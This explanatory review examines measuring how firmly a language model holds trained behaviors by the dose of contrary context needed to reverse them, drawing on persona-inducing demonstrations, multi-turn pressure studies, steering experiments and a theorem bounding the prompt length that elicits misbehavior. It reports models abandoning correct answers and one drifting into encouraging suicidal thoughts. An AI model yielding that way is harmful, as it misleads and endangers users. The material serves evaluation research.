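# Measuring how strongly a trained behavior is held by how much context it takes to reverse it

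## What is being measured, and why anyone would measure it

Training gives a language model dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way across many prompts. For example, the model speaks as an AI assistant, refuses dangerous requests, and keeps to a correct answer when a user disagrees. Text in the prompt can reverse many of these dispositions. A small, recent body of research examines whether the amount of text needed measures how strongly training instilled the behavior.

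Suppose two models answer as a normal assistant in every test their developers run. A researcher then fills the prompt with question-and-answer pairs in which the answers clearly come from a person with a birthplace, a mother and favorite music. The first model starts answering as that person after five pairs, and the second only after about a hundred. Although the ordinary tests showed no difference between them, the second model seems to hold its assistant behavior more firmly. The number of pairs needed to change a model's behavior looks like a way to measure that firmness.

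Those counts are invented, though the smaller one is realistic. Kim, Berczi and Ududec tested thirteen models on nine figures, putting biographical facts about one figure at a time into the prompt, and the share of answers given as that figure crossed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. The number needed varied by model in an earlier experiment by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B crossed 50% at about six facts, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B needed the most facts of the three models compared.

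### Training, prompts and the baseline rate

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. After the main training on a very large body of text, developers usually fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen material. The assistant manner comes largely from this later stage, which according to *The Assistant Axis* (2026) may include fine-tuning on curated conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training against a written specification of good behavior.

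In-context learning changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) distinguish fine-tuning, which updates the weights, from in-context learning, which works through activations, the temporary values a model computes as it reads. The old behavior returns in a new conversation without the added text.

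The context used to reverse a behavior is often a set of demonstrations, also called shots, which are worked examples, usually a question with an answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that ask whether a given statement is something the model would say, each followed by the answer a psychopath or a narcissist would give. After enough of these, the model answers the next question the same way. The baseline rate is how often the model answers that way with no demonstrations, for example 2% if it gives the narcissist's answer to 2 of 100 new questions.

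### Three kinds of dose

Researchers call the amount of context a dose, borrowing the term and many of the methods for analyzing it from pharmacology. They have used three kinds of dose, and the numbers are more meaningful on some of these scales than on others.

The number of demonstrations is the cleanest measure of how much context a model gets. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested vision-language models with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations and kept the rest of the instructions the same. It used ten fixed sets of examples for each count, so that no result depended on one lucky set, and balanced the answers where possible, so that a model could not gain by repeating the most common one. But the effect of an example can also depend on its position. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), which studied demonstrations whose labels override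 the meaning of the text, a single corrective example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% against seven opposing ones when it came last, right before the question, and had no effect when it came first. A description of the dose should therefore include the order of the demonstrations as well as their number.

Turns of conversation can also be counted, as can the words in an argument, but the content of a turn can vary. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a second language model plays a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns, reading each reply and choosing its next challenge from a menu of 24 tactics. This is closer to a real argument than a fixed script is, but two models at turn ten have faced different challenges, partly because of their own replies.

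Grading instructions or challenges by strength only ranks them, and sometimes ranks them poorly. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges of other text and challenged their verdicts at four levels of "increasing sophistication": mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and an invented consensus of reviewers. In ten of the fourteen judging tasks, mild doubt overturned more verdicts than the counterargument did. On one safety task, the four levels overturned 28%, 18%, 20% and 29% of verdicts, respectively. Even a correct ranking would not have shown how much stronger one level was than another.

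Some interventions do not have levels. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives system prompts, the instructions placed before a conversation, a single row in its results because they "have no dose axis", while facts in the prompt get a row for each count. Other studies combine interventions that can be counted with ones that can't. To test false facts implanted in models, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a hostile instruction and a four-turn debate. It also asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, which is a count, and for increasingly rigorous analysis, which has levels but no count.

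### The curve and its two readings

The rate of the opposing behavior, plotted against the dose, usually follows an S-shaped curve. The curve starts flat at the baseline rate, climbs, and then flattens again at a ceiling, which may be below 100%. The slope describes how abruptly the curve climbs, and the midpoint is the dose at which it has climbed halfway. Bigelow and colleagues describe the same pattern for demonstrations, where behavior changes slowly, then fast around a transition point that is typically near a probability of one half, then hardly at all.

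Pharmacologists fit such data with a formula that has one number for each of the four features. Written for a rising curve, the version in *Simple, robust and near optimal designs* comes to:

response = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + (midpoint / dose)^slope)

The two invented models have a floor of 0%, a ceiling of 100% and a slope of 2, with midpoints of 5 and 100 demonstrations respectively. One way to compare them is to fix the effect and measure the dose, which here is the number of demonstrations needed to change half the answers. This gives 5 for the first model and 100 for the second. The other way is to fix the dose and measure the effect. With ten demonstrations, 80% of the first model's answers have changed and 1% of the second's. With one demonstration the figures are 4% and 0.01%, and with five hundred they are 99.99% and 96%. Anyone who tested only at one or only at five hundred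 would conclude that the two models are much alike.

Real models do this too. When Tang and colleagues questioned models on the basis of false facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had given in on 51 of 100 items within five turns and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 50, a tie. Within ten turns it was 93 against 76. (The counts include a few items, six for Gemini and eight for DeepSeek, where the model never stated the correct position to begin with.)

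Fixing the effect avoids that dependence, but the dose sought may lie outside the range tested. On the false facts, GPT-5.6 Terra reached 50% between turns 10 and 15. On a second set of questions, built on stereotypes, it had given in on only 20% by turn 25, so its threshold lies beyond turn 25, if it has one. Tang and colleagues also report the average turn of collapse, counting a conversation that never collapses as 25. For GPT-5.6 Terra on the stereotypes, that average is 22.6, which reflects the cap more than the model's behavior.

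The midpoint also has two definitions, which can give different doses. *Dose-Response Analysis Using R*, a guide to software for fitting these curves, distinguishes the dose that takes the response halfway between its floor and ceiling from the dose that takes a probability to an absolute level such as 50%. It describes the absolute kind as usually more relevant for yes-or-no outcomes. The reversal threshold, the dose at which the opposing behavior becomes as likely as the trained one, is of the absolute kind. The two midpoints coincide when the floor is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. They differ in the data of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where the share of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B took on a historical figure's identity leveled off at about 50% with 32 facts. The halfway point of that curve is about 25%, while the absolute threshold of 50% is at the far end.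 The curve is also an average across figures. The model took on some famous figures 80 to 100% of the time and some obscure ones never, so the average describes neither group.

### What "deeply instilled" can mean

People who call a behavior deeply instilled may mean any of three things. The first is the amount of training, measured in examples, steps, or passes over the data. The second is resistance, or how hard the behavior is to change afterwards. The third is reach, or how far the training has affected behavior it did not directly target. There is good evidence that these three need not rise and fall together.

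Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" by resistance, reach, and whether an implanted fact produces internal activity in the model similar to that of a true one. Among other methods, they tried the most convincing system prompts they could find. The prompted model showed reach, applying the false fact in related tasks, sometimes several logical steps removed, but it lacked resistance and often abandoned the fact when challenged. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that support the same fact mostly produced both reach and resistance, although blatant falsehoods stayed fragile.

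*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite combination. It scores separately how firmly a model keeps to an assumed character and how far its answers on questions of value shift. A model speaking as Curie kept to the role, and its answers hardly shifted. But the second score counts only movement toward harmful answers, so a kindly character would score near zero on it even if its influence spread widely.

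Reach also varies for reasons other than the amount of training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) traces it to the relation between the character that the training context evokes and the model's default one. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that under ordinary fine-tuning the rate of a trained persona inside its training domain often predicts the rate outside it, but the relation changes with which layers of the network the training updates. (Where that paper speaks of depth, it means position in the stack of layers.)

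The amount of context needed to reverse a trained behavior is supposed to indicate how much training went into it. If one behavior reverses after five examples and another after a hundred, a developer would conclude that training instilled the second more strongly. This inference has to be tested against evidence, and it could fail in several ways.

Models differ in how much they learn from each example, and this affects the threshold. In the equation that Bigelow and colleagues give, the threshold depends on both this rate and the starting odds, but only the starting odds are supposed to record training. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, fit the two separately for the same reason. The examples may also be poor evidence for any particular persona. In the earlier in-context experiments, Berczi and colleagues gave models up to 90 facts about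 German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names and saw essentially no change of persona. They suggest that such facts do not point to any coherent character, in which case the threshold is high because the examples are weak, not because the model holds its trained behavior especially firmly.

Resistance can appear even without training to produce it. In *Personascope*, a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 hold the character of Voldemort at least as firmly as fine-tuning did on every measure of identity, including its responses to requests to drop the act. This happened with models that take on characters readily, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed an assistant.

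The model may also be role-playing when its behavior changes. A reader who repeated some of the in-context experiments saw Llama 3.3 70B remark that the questions seemed to be building a profile of someone, and Berczi and colleagues agreed that persona change through examples "is largely role-play". If so, the amount of context needed to reverse a behavior may partly measure how quickly a model recognizes a role-play and joins in, rather than how strongly training instilled the behavior.

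### Why ordinary tests are not enough

A developer who tests for a behavior and sees it 99 or 100 times in 100 can't tell from that test whether further training is still strengthening the behavior, or whether a rival model holds it far more weakly. This matters because a behavior can give way during a conversation. In one that *The Assistant Axis* describes, Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from its assistant character while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

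Models with the same perfect score on a first answer can differ widely in how often they later give in. On the stereotype questions in *SPINE*, all four commercial models answered every item correctly on the first turn. Within five turns, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on none of the 100 items, Claude Sonnet 5 on 9, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 30 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 41. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, so its own figure deserves some caution, but a human checker agreed with the judge on 90% of a sample from this set, and the differences between models are far too large for judging error to explain.

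Steadiness under mild disturbance is also a poor guide to how well a behavior holds under sustained pressure. *Jagged Judges* measured how often models changed their verdicts when nothing relevant had changed, for instance when the same question was repeated or random characters were added to the system prompt. The nine models did so 2% to 9% of the time, and a persuasion rate has to exceed this baseline to be evidence of persuasion. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest at 2%, but under sustained pressure it was the fourth most persuadable, at 44%. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) challenged four models over successive rounds. Nemotron 3 Super 120B gave in least often in the first round, 23.6% of the time, but recovered worst when the pressure continued.

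## What the threshold would mean if a model weighed context as evidence

Separating the effect of training on the threshold from the effects of the examples and the model's learning speed requires a theory of how demonstrations combine with a trained tendency. In the March 2026 revision of their paper, Bigelow and colleagues propose that the demonstrations act as evidence and the trained tendency as prior odds under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new data. Their proposal gives an equation for the reversal threshold, which can be used to work out how much of the threshold could reflect training.

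### From prior odds to a threshold

Picture a prompt full of questions that a narcissist has answered. The theory allows two descriptions of the speaker: a narcissist, or anyone else. Bigelow and colleagues call the probability of the first description the model's "belief" in the persona, though for the derivation it is only a number that predicts the next answer. Dividing that probability by the probability of the second description gives the odds of the persona. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

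odds after the demonstrations = odds before them × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the demonstrations are if a narcissist is speaking with how probable they are otherwise. Suppose the odds beforehand are 1 to 1,000, and the demonstrations are fifty times more probable from a narcissist than from anyone else. The odds afterwards are 1 to 20. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

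log-odds after = prior log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

In the paper, b is the prior log-odds, the term that training should shift. For odds of 1 to 1,000, b is −6.9.

The other term depends on how evidence builds up, and Bigelow and colleagues make two assumptions about this. The first, taken from a study of how people learn concepts, is that a description loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer that contradicts it. Every answer in their prompts fits the persona, so only the rival description loses log-likelihood, by the same amount with each demonstration. With this assumption alone, the log-odds would rise linearly, and the hundredth demonstration would count as much as the first.

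Earlier studies of long prompts found that later demonstrations count for less, in a pattern close to a power law. The second assumption is therefore that the nth demonstration contributes an amount of evidence proportional to n^(−α), where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast the contributions shrink. The total from N demonstrations is approximately γN^(1−α), where γ is a constant that sets the overall strength of the evidence. With α at 0, every demonstration counts equally. With α at 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling the evidence takes four times as many demonstrations.

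Putting the two terms together gives

log-odds(N) = b + γN^(1−α)

and a log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which produces the S-shaped curve. The reversal threshold, N*, is the dose at which the log-odds reach zero:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

The formula needs b to be negative. If b is zero or above, the model already shows the opposing behavior at least half the time and there is nothing to reverse. (One intermediate equation in the paper carries minus signs that do not match this final form. Under the usual definition of the S-shaped function it would make the persona rarer as examples accumulate.)

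The dose-response formula used in pharmacology treats the floor of the curve and its midpoint as independent parameters. Under the Bayesian model, both depend on b. If b is −6.9, the behavior starts at a rate of 0.1%, and the same value of b goes into the threshold. The theoretical case for measuring firmness by dose rests on this link. If it holds, researchers can use an observable crossover point to learn about a starting rate that may be too low to observe.

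### Three quantities in one number

If γ is 1 and α is 0.5, N* is the square of b, the prior log-odds. A behavior with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 then has a threshold of about 48 demonstrations. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, b is −13.8 and the threshold is about 191. The second behavior starts out a thousand times less likely than the first, its prior log-odds are twice as far from zero, and its threshold is four times as high. The factor of four depends on α, so it doesn't mean the second behavior is four times as deeply instilled.

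The thresholds also move when the prior does not:

| Strength and discount of the evidence | Prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Prior odds 1 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1, α = 0.5 | 48 | 191 |
| γ = 2, α = 0.5 | 12 | 48 |
| γ = 1, α = 0.6 | 125 | 709 |

The threshold depends on γ and α as well as on the prior log-odds. Doubling γ cuts the first threshold from 48 to 12 and the second from 191 to 48. Two models that both reverse at 48 demonstrations could therefore differ a thousandfold in their odds of showing the behavior before any context. Raising α by a tenth changes the thresholds even more, because α is in the exponent.

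Thresholds rank two behaviors correctly by prior odds if the behaviors share the same γ and the same α, because the one with the lower prior odds always has the higher threshold. Raising each threshold to the power 1 − α also recovers the spacing. In the example, this means taking square roots, which turns 48 and 191 back into 6.9 and 13.8. Such a comparison best suits a single model given the same demonstrations at successive stages of training, provided that training shifts b and leaves γ and α unchanged. Whether it does has to be tested. Comparisons between different models also require γ and α to match, but there is less reason to expect a match because the models have no shared starting point.

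Large thresholds are also sensitive to small changes in the evidence, because each later demonstration shifts the odds so little. With γ at 1 and α at 0.5, the first demonstration multiplies the odds by 2.7 and the forty-eighth multiplies them by less than 1.08. A γ just 10% lower would move the crossover from 48 demonstrations to 59.

### A test with a second dose

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation with a second kind of dose alongside the demonstrations. Activation steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. To find the direction for a persona, they recorded activations on two contrasting sets of text, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. They then added that direction at a single layer, multiplied by a strength m that could be positive or negative. On the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions,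 steering should shift the log-odds by a fixed amount a·m whatever the prompt contains:

log-odds(N, m) = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

N*(m) = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the worked example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would lower the threshold from 48 to 24 demonstrations, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 79.

The experiment uses steering as a stand-in for training, since the study did not vary how much training any model received. Steering moves the prior term up and down in known steps while the demonstrations stay the same. If the equation is right, the crossover should move by the predicted amount each time.

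The main model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Each of the five main datasets had 1,000 yes/no questions covering one persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, or the belief that life has no meaning. The persona's answer was "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model could not match the persona by always answering "Yes". The researchers tried 25 prompt lengths, from 0 to 128 demonstrations, at each steering strength. For each combination, they drew 100 random sequences of demonstrations and averaged the results. They read the probability of "Yes" and "No" directly from the model's output instead of sampling answers. They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to 725 of these averages for each model and persona.

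On data withheld from the fitting, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five low-prior personas, and the predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. Two other small models gave similar results, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, the probabilities again correlated at 0.98. On traits that models already lean toward, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87. It was 0.96 on a task in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news.

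These correlations are good evidence that steering and demonstrations add up in log-odds. They are much weaker evidence that someone could measure a model at 0 to 16 demonstrations and predict a crossover at 100, which is the forecast a developer would want. The withheld data were always steering strengths, three neighboring ones at a time in nearly every round, and never numbers of demonstrations, so every prediction came from a fit that included all 25 prompt lengths at other strengths. A correlation can also be high when predictions are consistently too high or too low, as long as they rise and fall with the data. Many of the measured averages sat on the plateau near 100%, where any S-shaped curve fits well, though Bigelow and colleagues weighted the fit to reduce the influence of the plateaus.

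The choice of personas also helped. The researchers picked behaviors that models rarely show by default, and expected the models to match them almost perfectly within 128 demonstrations. This makes sense for studying the shape of a curve, because the whole curve is visible. But it also means the main test includes no behavior that persists past the end of the range, and a measure of firmness would be most interesting for such behaviors.

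Two of their results show how the three quantities can be confused. Narcissism had a later crossover than the other four personas in Llama-3.1-8B. Small amounts of steering also moved narcissism less, and the researchers suggest that the narcissism data carry a weaker signal of the persona. In the equation, a weak signal is a low γ, which raises the threshold even when the prior is the same, so the later crossover isn't enough to conclude that training suppressed narcissism most firmly. The 70B model began to match the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. It may hold its assistant behavior more loosely or learn more from each example, and we can't tell which from the crossover alone.

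The researchers acknowledge other limits. The theory covers only concepts with two sides, the persona or its absence, and they built steering directions by only one method. Steering beyond a certain strength, which varied by persona, broke the pattern, and the models' answers drifted to an even split between "Yes" and "No" even after long prompts. In some models, including Microsoft's phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at all. The researchers suggest that such models may represent the persona in some non-linear way, that the method for finding the direction may be at fault, or that the models may not represent the persona distinctly enough to steer. Because steering could not move the prior term in those models, that half of the theory went untested there.

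The equation also describes averages better than individual prompts. Bigelow and colleagues compare this to findings in psychology that crowds can behave optimally when their individual members do not. A developer can therefore infer little from a threshold of 48 about how long a prompt it will take to reverse the behavior in a particular conversation. The equation also has no term for the order of the demonstrations, although *In-Context Fixation* found that the position of a single corrective example could decide the answer.

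### Why not read the prior from the baseline rate?

If the goal is to find b, measuring it directly seems simpler than finding the threshold. With zero demonstrations, the evidence term vanishes and the log-odds equal b. A developer could ask the question with an empty context, record how often the opposing behavior appears, and take the logarithm of the odds. A baseline rate of 0.1% gives a b of about −6.9. On this view, the threshold is a worse measure of b because it also depends on γ and α.

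Small rates are hard to measure. The 2024 paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* notes that when a behavior's probability is well below 1/n, a sample of n answers almost always contains no instance of it. A test of 100 questions would miss a one-in-a-thousand behavior about 90% of the time and a one-in-a-million behavior almost every time, so it would usually give both a score of zero. About 3,000 answers would usually expose the first behavior, but estimating the rate of the second would take millions.

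The threshold avoids this problem because it is measured at prompt lengths where the behavior is common. With the figures from the worked example, a researcher could take 100 answers at each of ten prompt lengths, 1,000 in all, and see one curve cross the halfway mark near 48 demonstrations and the other near 191. A one-in-a-billion behavior would cross at about 429. Finding that threshold would take longer prompts but hardly more answers, while direct sampling would take billions. This works only if γ and α are equal for the behaviors in question. If they are not, the researcher doesn't know what the threshold measures.

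Differences between tiny rates matter because so many people use these models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. At a million conversations a day, a one-in-a-thousand behavior appears about a thousand times a day and a one-in-a-million behavior about once.

The objection still holds wherever token probabilities are available. A language model computes an exact probability, however small, for every possible next token (the unit of text it produces), so a yes/no question doesn't require sampling. Bigelow and colleagues ran experiments of this kind, including some prompts with zero demonstrations. They estimated b by fitting the curve, but a developer in their position could have looked up the log-odds of the persona's answer in an empty context, and a threshold would have added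 nothing to the estimate of the prior. Comparing the fitted b with the directly measured log-odds is still useful, because if they disagree, the curve's starting point is an artifact of the formula.

But most behaviors that developers worry about are not single tokens. A model can encourage a user's delusion in countless wordings, and the probability of the behavior is the sum of all their probabilities, which no one can read directly from the model. Specialized methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs have so far made errors in both directions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that one approach, which searches for inputs that trigger the output, often finds none for the rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero. Another method, which uses the statistics of the model's activations, tends to overestimate rare events. These methods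 also measure something slightly different, which is how often a randomly drawn input makes a model produce a particular token, so their error rates apply only loosely to estimates of prior odds.

A compromise is to measure the curve at a few doses where the behavior is neither very rare nor nearly certain, and extrapolate back to zero. The result then depends heavily on the formula used to extrapolate. In the worked example with prior odds of 1 to 1,000, if a researcher measures the log-odds at 25 and 100 demonstrations, extrapolating with the right formula, which uses the square root of N, gives back 1 to 1,000. A straight line through the same two points gives prior odds of about 1 to 36. Other formulas are also plausible, such as the one from Arora and colleagues, who multiply the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient instead of raising it to a power.

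How much the redundancy objection matters depends on what the developer wants to know. For estimating what training did to the prior, reading the baseline directly is better whenever possible. But the baseline can't replace the threshold if the developer wants to know how much contrary context a behavior can withstand, because two models with the same b may reverse at different points, one at 12 demonstrations and the other at 48. The influence of γ is then part of what the developer wants to measure.

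### A bound on how much context is enough

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) had already applied similar reasoning to a different problem. They asked whether a prompt can always make a model that rarely misbehaves misbehave and, if so, what prompt length is guaranteed to be enough.

They treat the model's output as a mixture of two components, one well-behaved and one ill-behaved. Call the weight of the ill-behaved component w. (Their paper writes it as α, which has nothing to do with the discount in the equation for N*.) Text in the prompt changes the weights of the components by Bayes' theorem, in proportion to how probable each component makes that text. Every sentence has a score between −1 and +1 for a given behavior, and the model counts as misaligned when the expected score of its next sentence comes within a small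 margin ε of a negative level that the ill-behaved component never rises above. The theorem states that some prompt achieves this with a length, in sentences, of

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Here β is a lower bound on how much each further sentence from the ill-behaved component raises, on average, the log odds of that component over the other. It acts as an evidence rate, and for small w, log(1/w) is approximately −b. With β at 1 and a margin of 0.1, a weight of one in a thousand gives a length of 10.6 sentences and a weight of one in a million gives 17.5, so making the unwanted behavior a thousand times rarer adds only about seven sentences. Doubling β halves both lengths.

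In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues show that under their assumptions the behavior should start to change at a length of roughly log(1/w)/β. This is Bigelow and colleagues' threshold equation with no discount on later evidence. In another appendix, Wolf and colleagues let the evidence per sentence shrink as a power of the length. The total evidence then grows as n^(1−η) for some η below 1, the same form as γN^(1−α).

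The restriction to η below 1 matters because a threshold might not exist without it. If the weight of each further sentence fell faster than 1/n, the total evidence would approach a ceiling, and no prompt would be long enough to overcome a sufficiently strong prior. Whether every trained behavior has a reversal threshold therefore depends on how quickly evidence loses its effect in a real model, which mathematics alone can't settle.

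The bound rests on several assumptions. The ill-behaved component must stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, and the two components must remain distinguishable by at least β however long the text becomes. The framework also assumes that each sentence has a true score for the behavior, and it covers only the next sentence, so a long reply that starts badly and recovers would count as a failure. The most important assumption is that the model can be split into one component that always misbehaves and another that doesn't, with the prompt determining the balance between them. The theorem therefore does not apply to a model that ignores its prompt and misbehaves in one sentence out of ten. Its weight for bad behavior looks like 10%, but no amount of context can raise it. Real models do respond to their prompts, but they may also ignore parts of them or change character halfway through,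 and to that extent they depart from the theory.

The result is also an upper bound. It guarantees that a prompt of a certain length is enough, but shorter ones may be enough too. So calculating a long bound for a behavior would not show that the behavior is hard to reverse.

Wolf and colleagues estimated the quantities in the bound for models in Meta's LLaMA family. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behavior and used it as a stand-in for the ill-behaved component. For traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, they estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30, which means a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20. For agreeableness in Llama 2 13B chat, the ratio of log(1/w) to β was about three sentences, and the model's behavior changed at about that length. A low threshold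 is thus compatible with a very low prior when each sentence carries strong evidence, at least if the stand-in resembles the real component.

The theorem extends to conversations, where the model's own replies become part of the context. A well-behaved reply is evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user must add text to offset it, and the total needed grows with the amount the model writes. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed at the start of the prompt, also raises the length guaranteed to reverse the behavior, in proportion to the instruction's own length. In the Llama experiment, such an instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. The theory gives a reason to expect different thresholds from a block of demonstrations and a real conversation, even for the same behavior in the same model.

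Wolf and colleagues repeated their experiment on the version of Llama 2 13B that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and found a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. They suggest that this training makes unwanted behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from wanted behavior, so that each unwanted sentence in the prompt counts for more. If so, the first effect raises the threshold and the second lowers it. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that training moves the prior log-odds from −3 to −15 and the evidence rate from 1 to 5. The threshold is then three sentences both before and after training, and a developer who looked only at the threshold would conclude that the training had done nothing.

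Wolf and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture, and there is little evidence for it. The evidence comes from two traits in one family of models, measured with the same stand-in method. They also fed the two versions text in different formats, because the chat model's turn markers have no special meaning in the earlier version, and the change of format alone could alter β. Fine-tuning one model by known amounts, and tracking b and the evidence rate separately at each stage, would be a much better test.

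## Small models trained by known amounts

In 2024, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned small models by known amounts to test whether fine-tuning changes only a model's prior or also what the model knows about the suppressed behavior. They trained the models from scratch, so they knew what the prior should be before fine-tuning and exactly how much fine-tuning they then applied against it.

### Five sources of text

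The training text came from five hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves with fixed probabilities among states an observer can't see, and emits a visible symbol at each step. All five sources used the same 50 symbols, and each supplied an equal share of the text. To predict the next symbol well, a model trained on this text has to infer from the earlier symbols which source it is reading. A language model faces a similar problem when it infers from a prompt whether a narcissist or an assistant is speaking.

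Arora and colleagues trained seven models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, ranging from 1 layer and 8 million weights to 16 layers and 114 million weights. All seven received about the same amount of computation, so the shallowest went through the data 80 times and the deepest 5 times. The models with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt and are excluded from the averages.

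Each example in the tests was a string of 3, 5, 8 or 10 symbols, and all the examples in a prompt came from the same source. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to the correct last symbol of each string. The model can identify the source better after reading more strings, so plotting this probability against the number of strings read gives a dose-response curve.

### Prior, efficiency and knowledge of the task

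The formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to these curves comes from Bayes' theorem, like the equation of Bigelow and colleagues. It compares two possibilities: the examples come from their true source, or they come from another one. With the terms rearranged, the log-odds of the true source after n examples are

log-odds(n) = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + K × n × log(P⁺/P⁻)

and the probability of the next example is

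w × P⁺ + (1 − w) × P⁻

where w is the probability that corresponds to those log-odds.

The ratio ρ⁺/ρ⁻ is the prior odds of the true source. P⁺ is the probability of an example if the model is certain of the true source, and P⁻ is its probability if the model is certain of a different source. Arora and colleagues treat P⁺ and P⁻ as the model's knowledge of each task. The efficiency K lets one example count for more or less than one Bayesian update, since an example can contain several tokens and some examples are more informative than others.

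Setting the log-odds to zero gives the threshold:

n* = −log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) / (K × log(P⁺/P⁻))

Here the evidence rate is K × log(P⁺/P⁻), regardless of how many examples the prompt contains. With P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.1 and K = 0.1, the threshold is 33 examples at prior odds of 1 to 1,000 and 66 at odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Halving K at odds of 1 to 1,000 also gives 66, so here too the threshold alone does not identify the prior.

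At this threshold the next example has a probability of 45%, halfway between 10% and 80%. The law therefore gives the dose at the midpoint of the curve, not the dose at which the behavior reaches 50%.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers could check the fitted priors against known values, because each source had supplied a fifth of the training text. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. The efficiency K rose with string length, as it should if longer strings are more informative. But the fitted priors were also closer to equal with longer strings. A model's prior should not depend on the strings later used to test it, so the fitted priors partly reflect the test.

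### What supervised fine-tuning changed

Arora and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on text from only one source. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of five epochs' worth (five full passes) of the original data. After each amount, they tested the model again with examples from the different sources and fitted the law to the new curves.

Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior abruptly concentrated on the favored source. Deeper models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point, even though they had made fewer passes through the original data. The largest amount of fine-tuning data was equal to all the data used in main training for the 16-layer model, but less than a fifth of it for the 3-layer model.

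A probability can change abruptly while its log-odds change steadily. Suppose each step of training lowers the log-odds of the suppressed sources by the same amount. Their probability then drops to nearly zero over a fairly short stretch, while the log-odds continue to fall. The threshold depends on the log-odds, so it could keep rising long after the probability has stopped visibly changing. Arora and colleagues interpret the fitted priors but do not convert them into thresholds, so it is unclear from their experiment whether the threshold rises steadily with the amount of training or jumps.

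Arora and colleagues report that light fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of each source largely intact. With more fine-tuning, the per-example probabilities for the four suppressed sources also fell, at about the same amount of training in models of every size. The claim that training moves only the prior therefore holds fairly well for these models after light supervised fine-tuning, but not after heavy fine-tuning.

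The fits also got worse with more fine-tuning. For the 12-layer model, the error of the Bayesian law was 0.029 after the least fine-tuning and 0.112 after the most. The error is the typical gap between curve and data divided by the average probability, so part of the increase comes from the probabilities falling. The fitted prior is therefore least reliable after the most fine-tuning.

A behavior can look weakly held in a model that never learned it well, which can distort comparisons between models. In a second set of runs, the researchers gave every model the same number of passes through the original data, which left the small models undertrained. The small models appeared to lose their knowledge of the suppressed sources much faster than the large ones, but the difference mostly disappeared when all models received equal computation.

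### What preference training changed

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. In this experiment, the preferred text came from the favored source and the rejected text from one of the other four. The training amounts were smaller, from 0.1% to 10% of five epochs of data.

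DPO lowered the per-example probabilities for every source, including the favored one. Arora and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. DPO also changed the shape of the curves, and every formula the researchers tried fitted worse as training increased. In the runs where the smaller models were undertrained, DPO distorted the curves so much that the average error, normally below 0.1, exceeded 27,000 for every formula.

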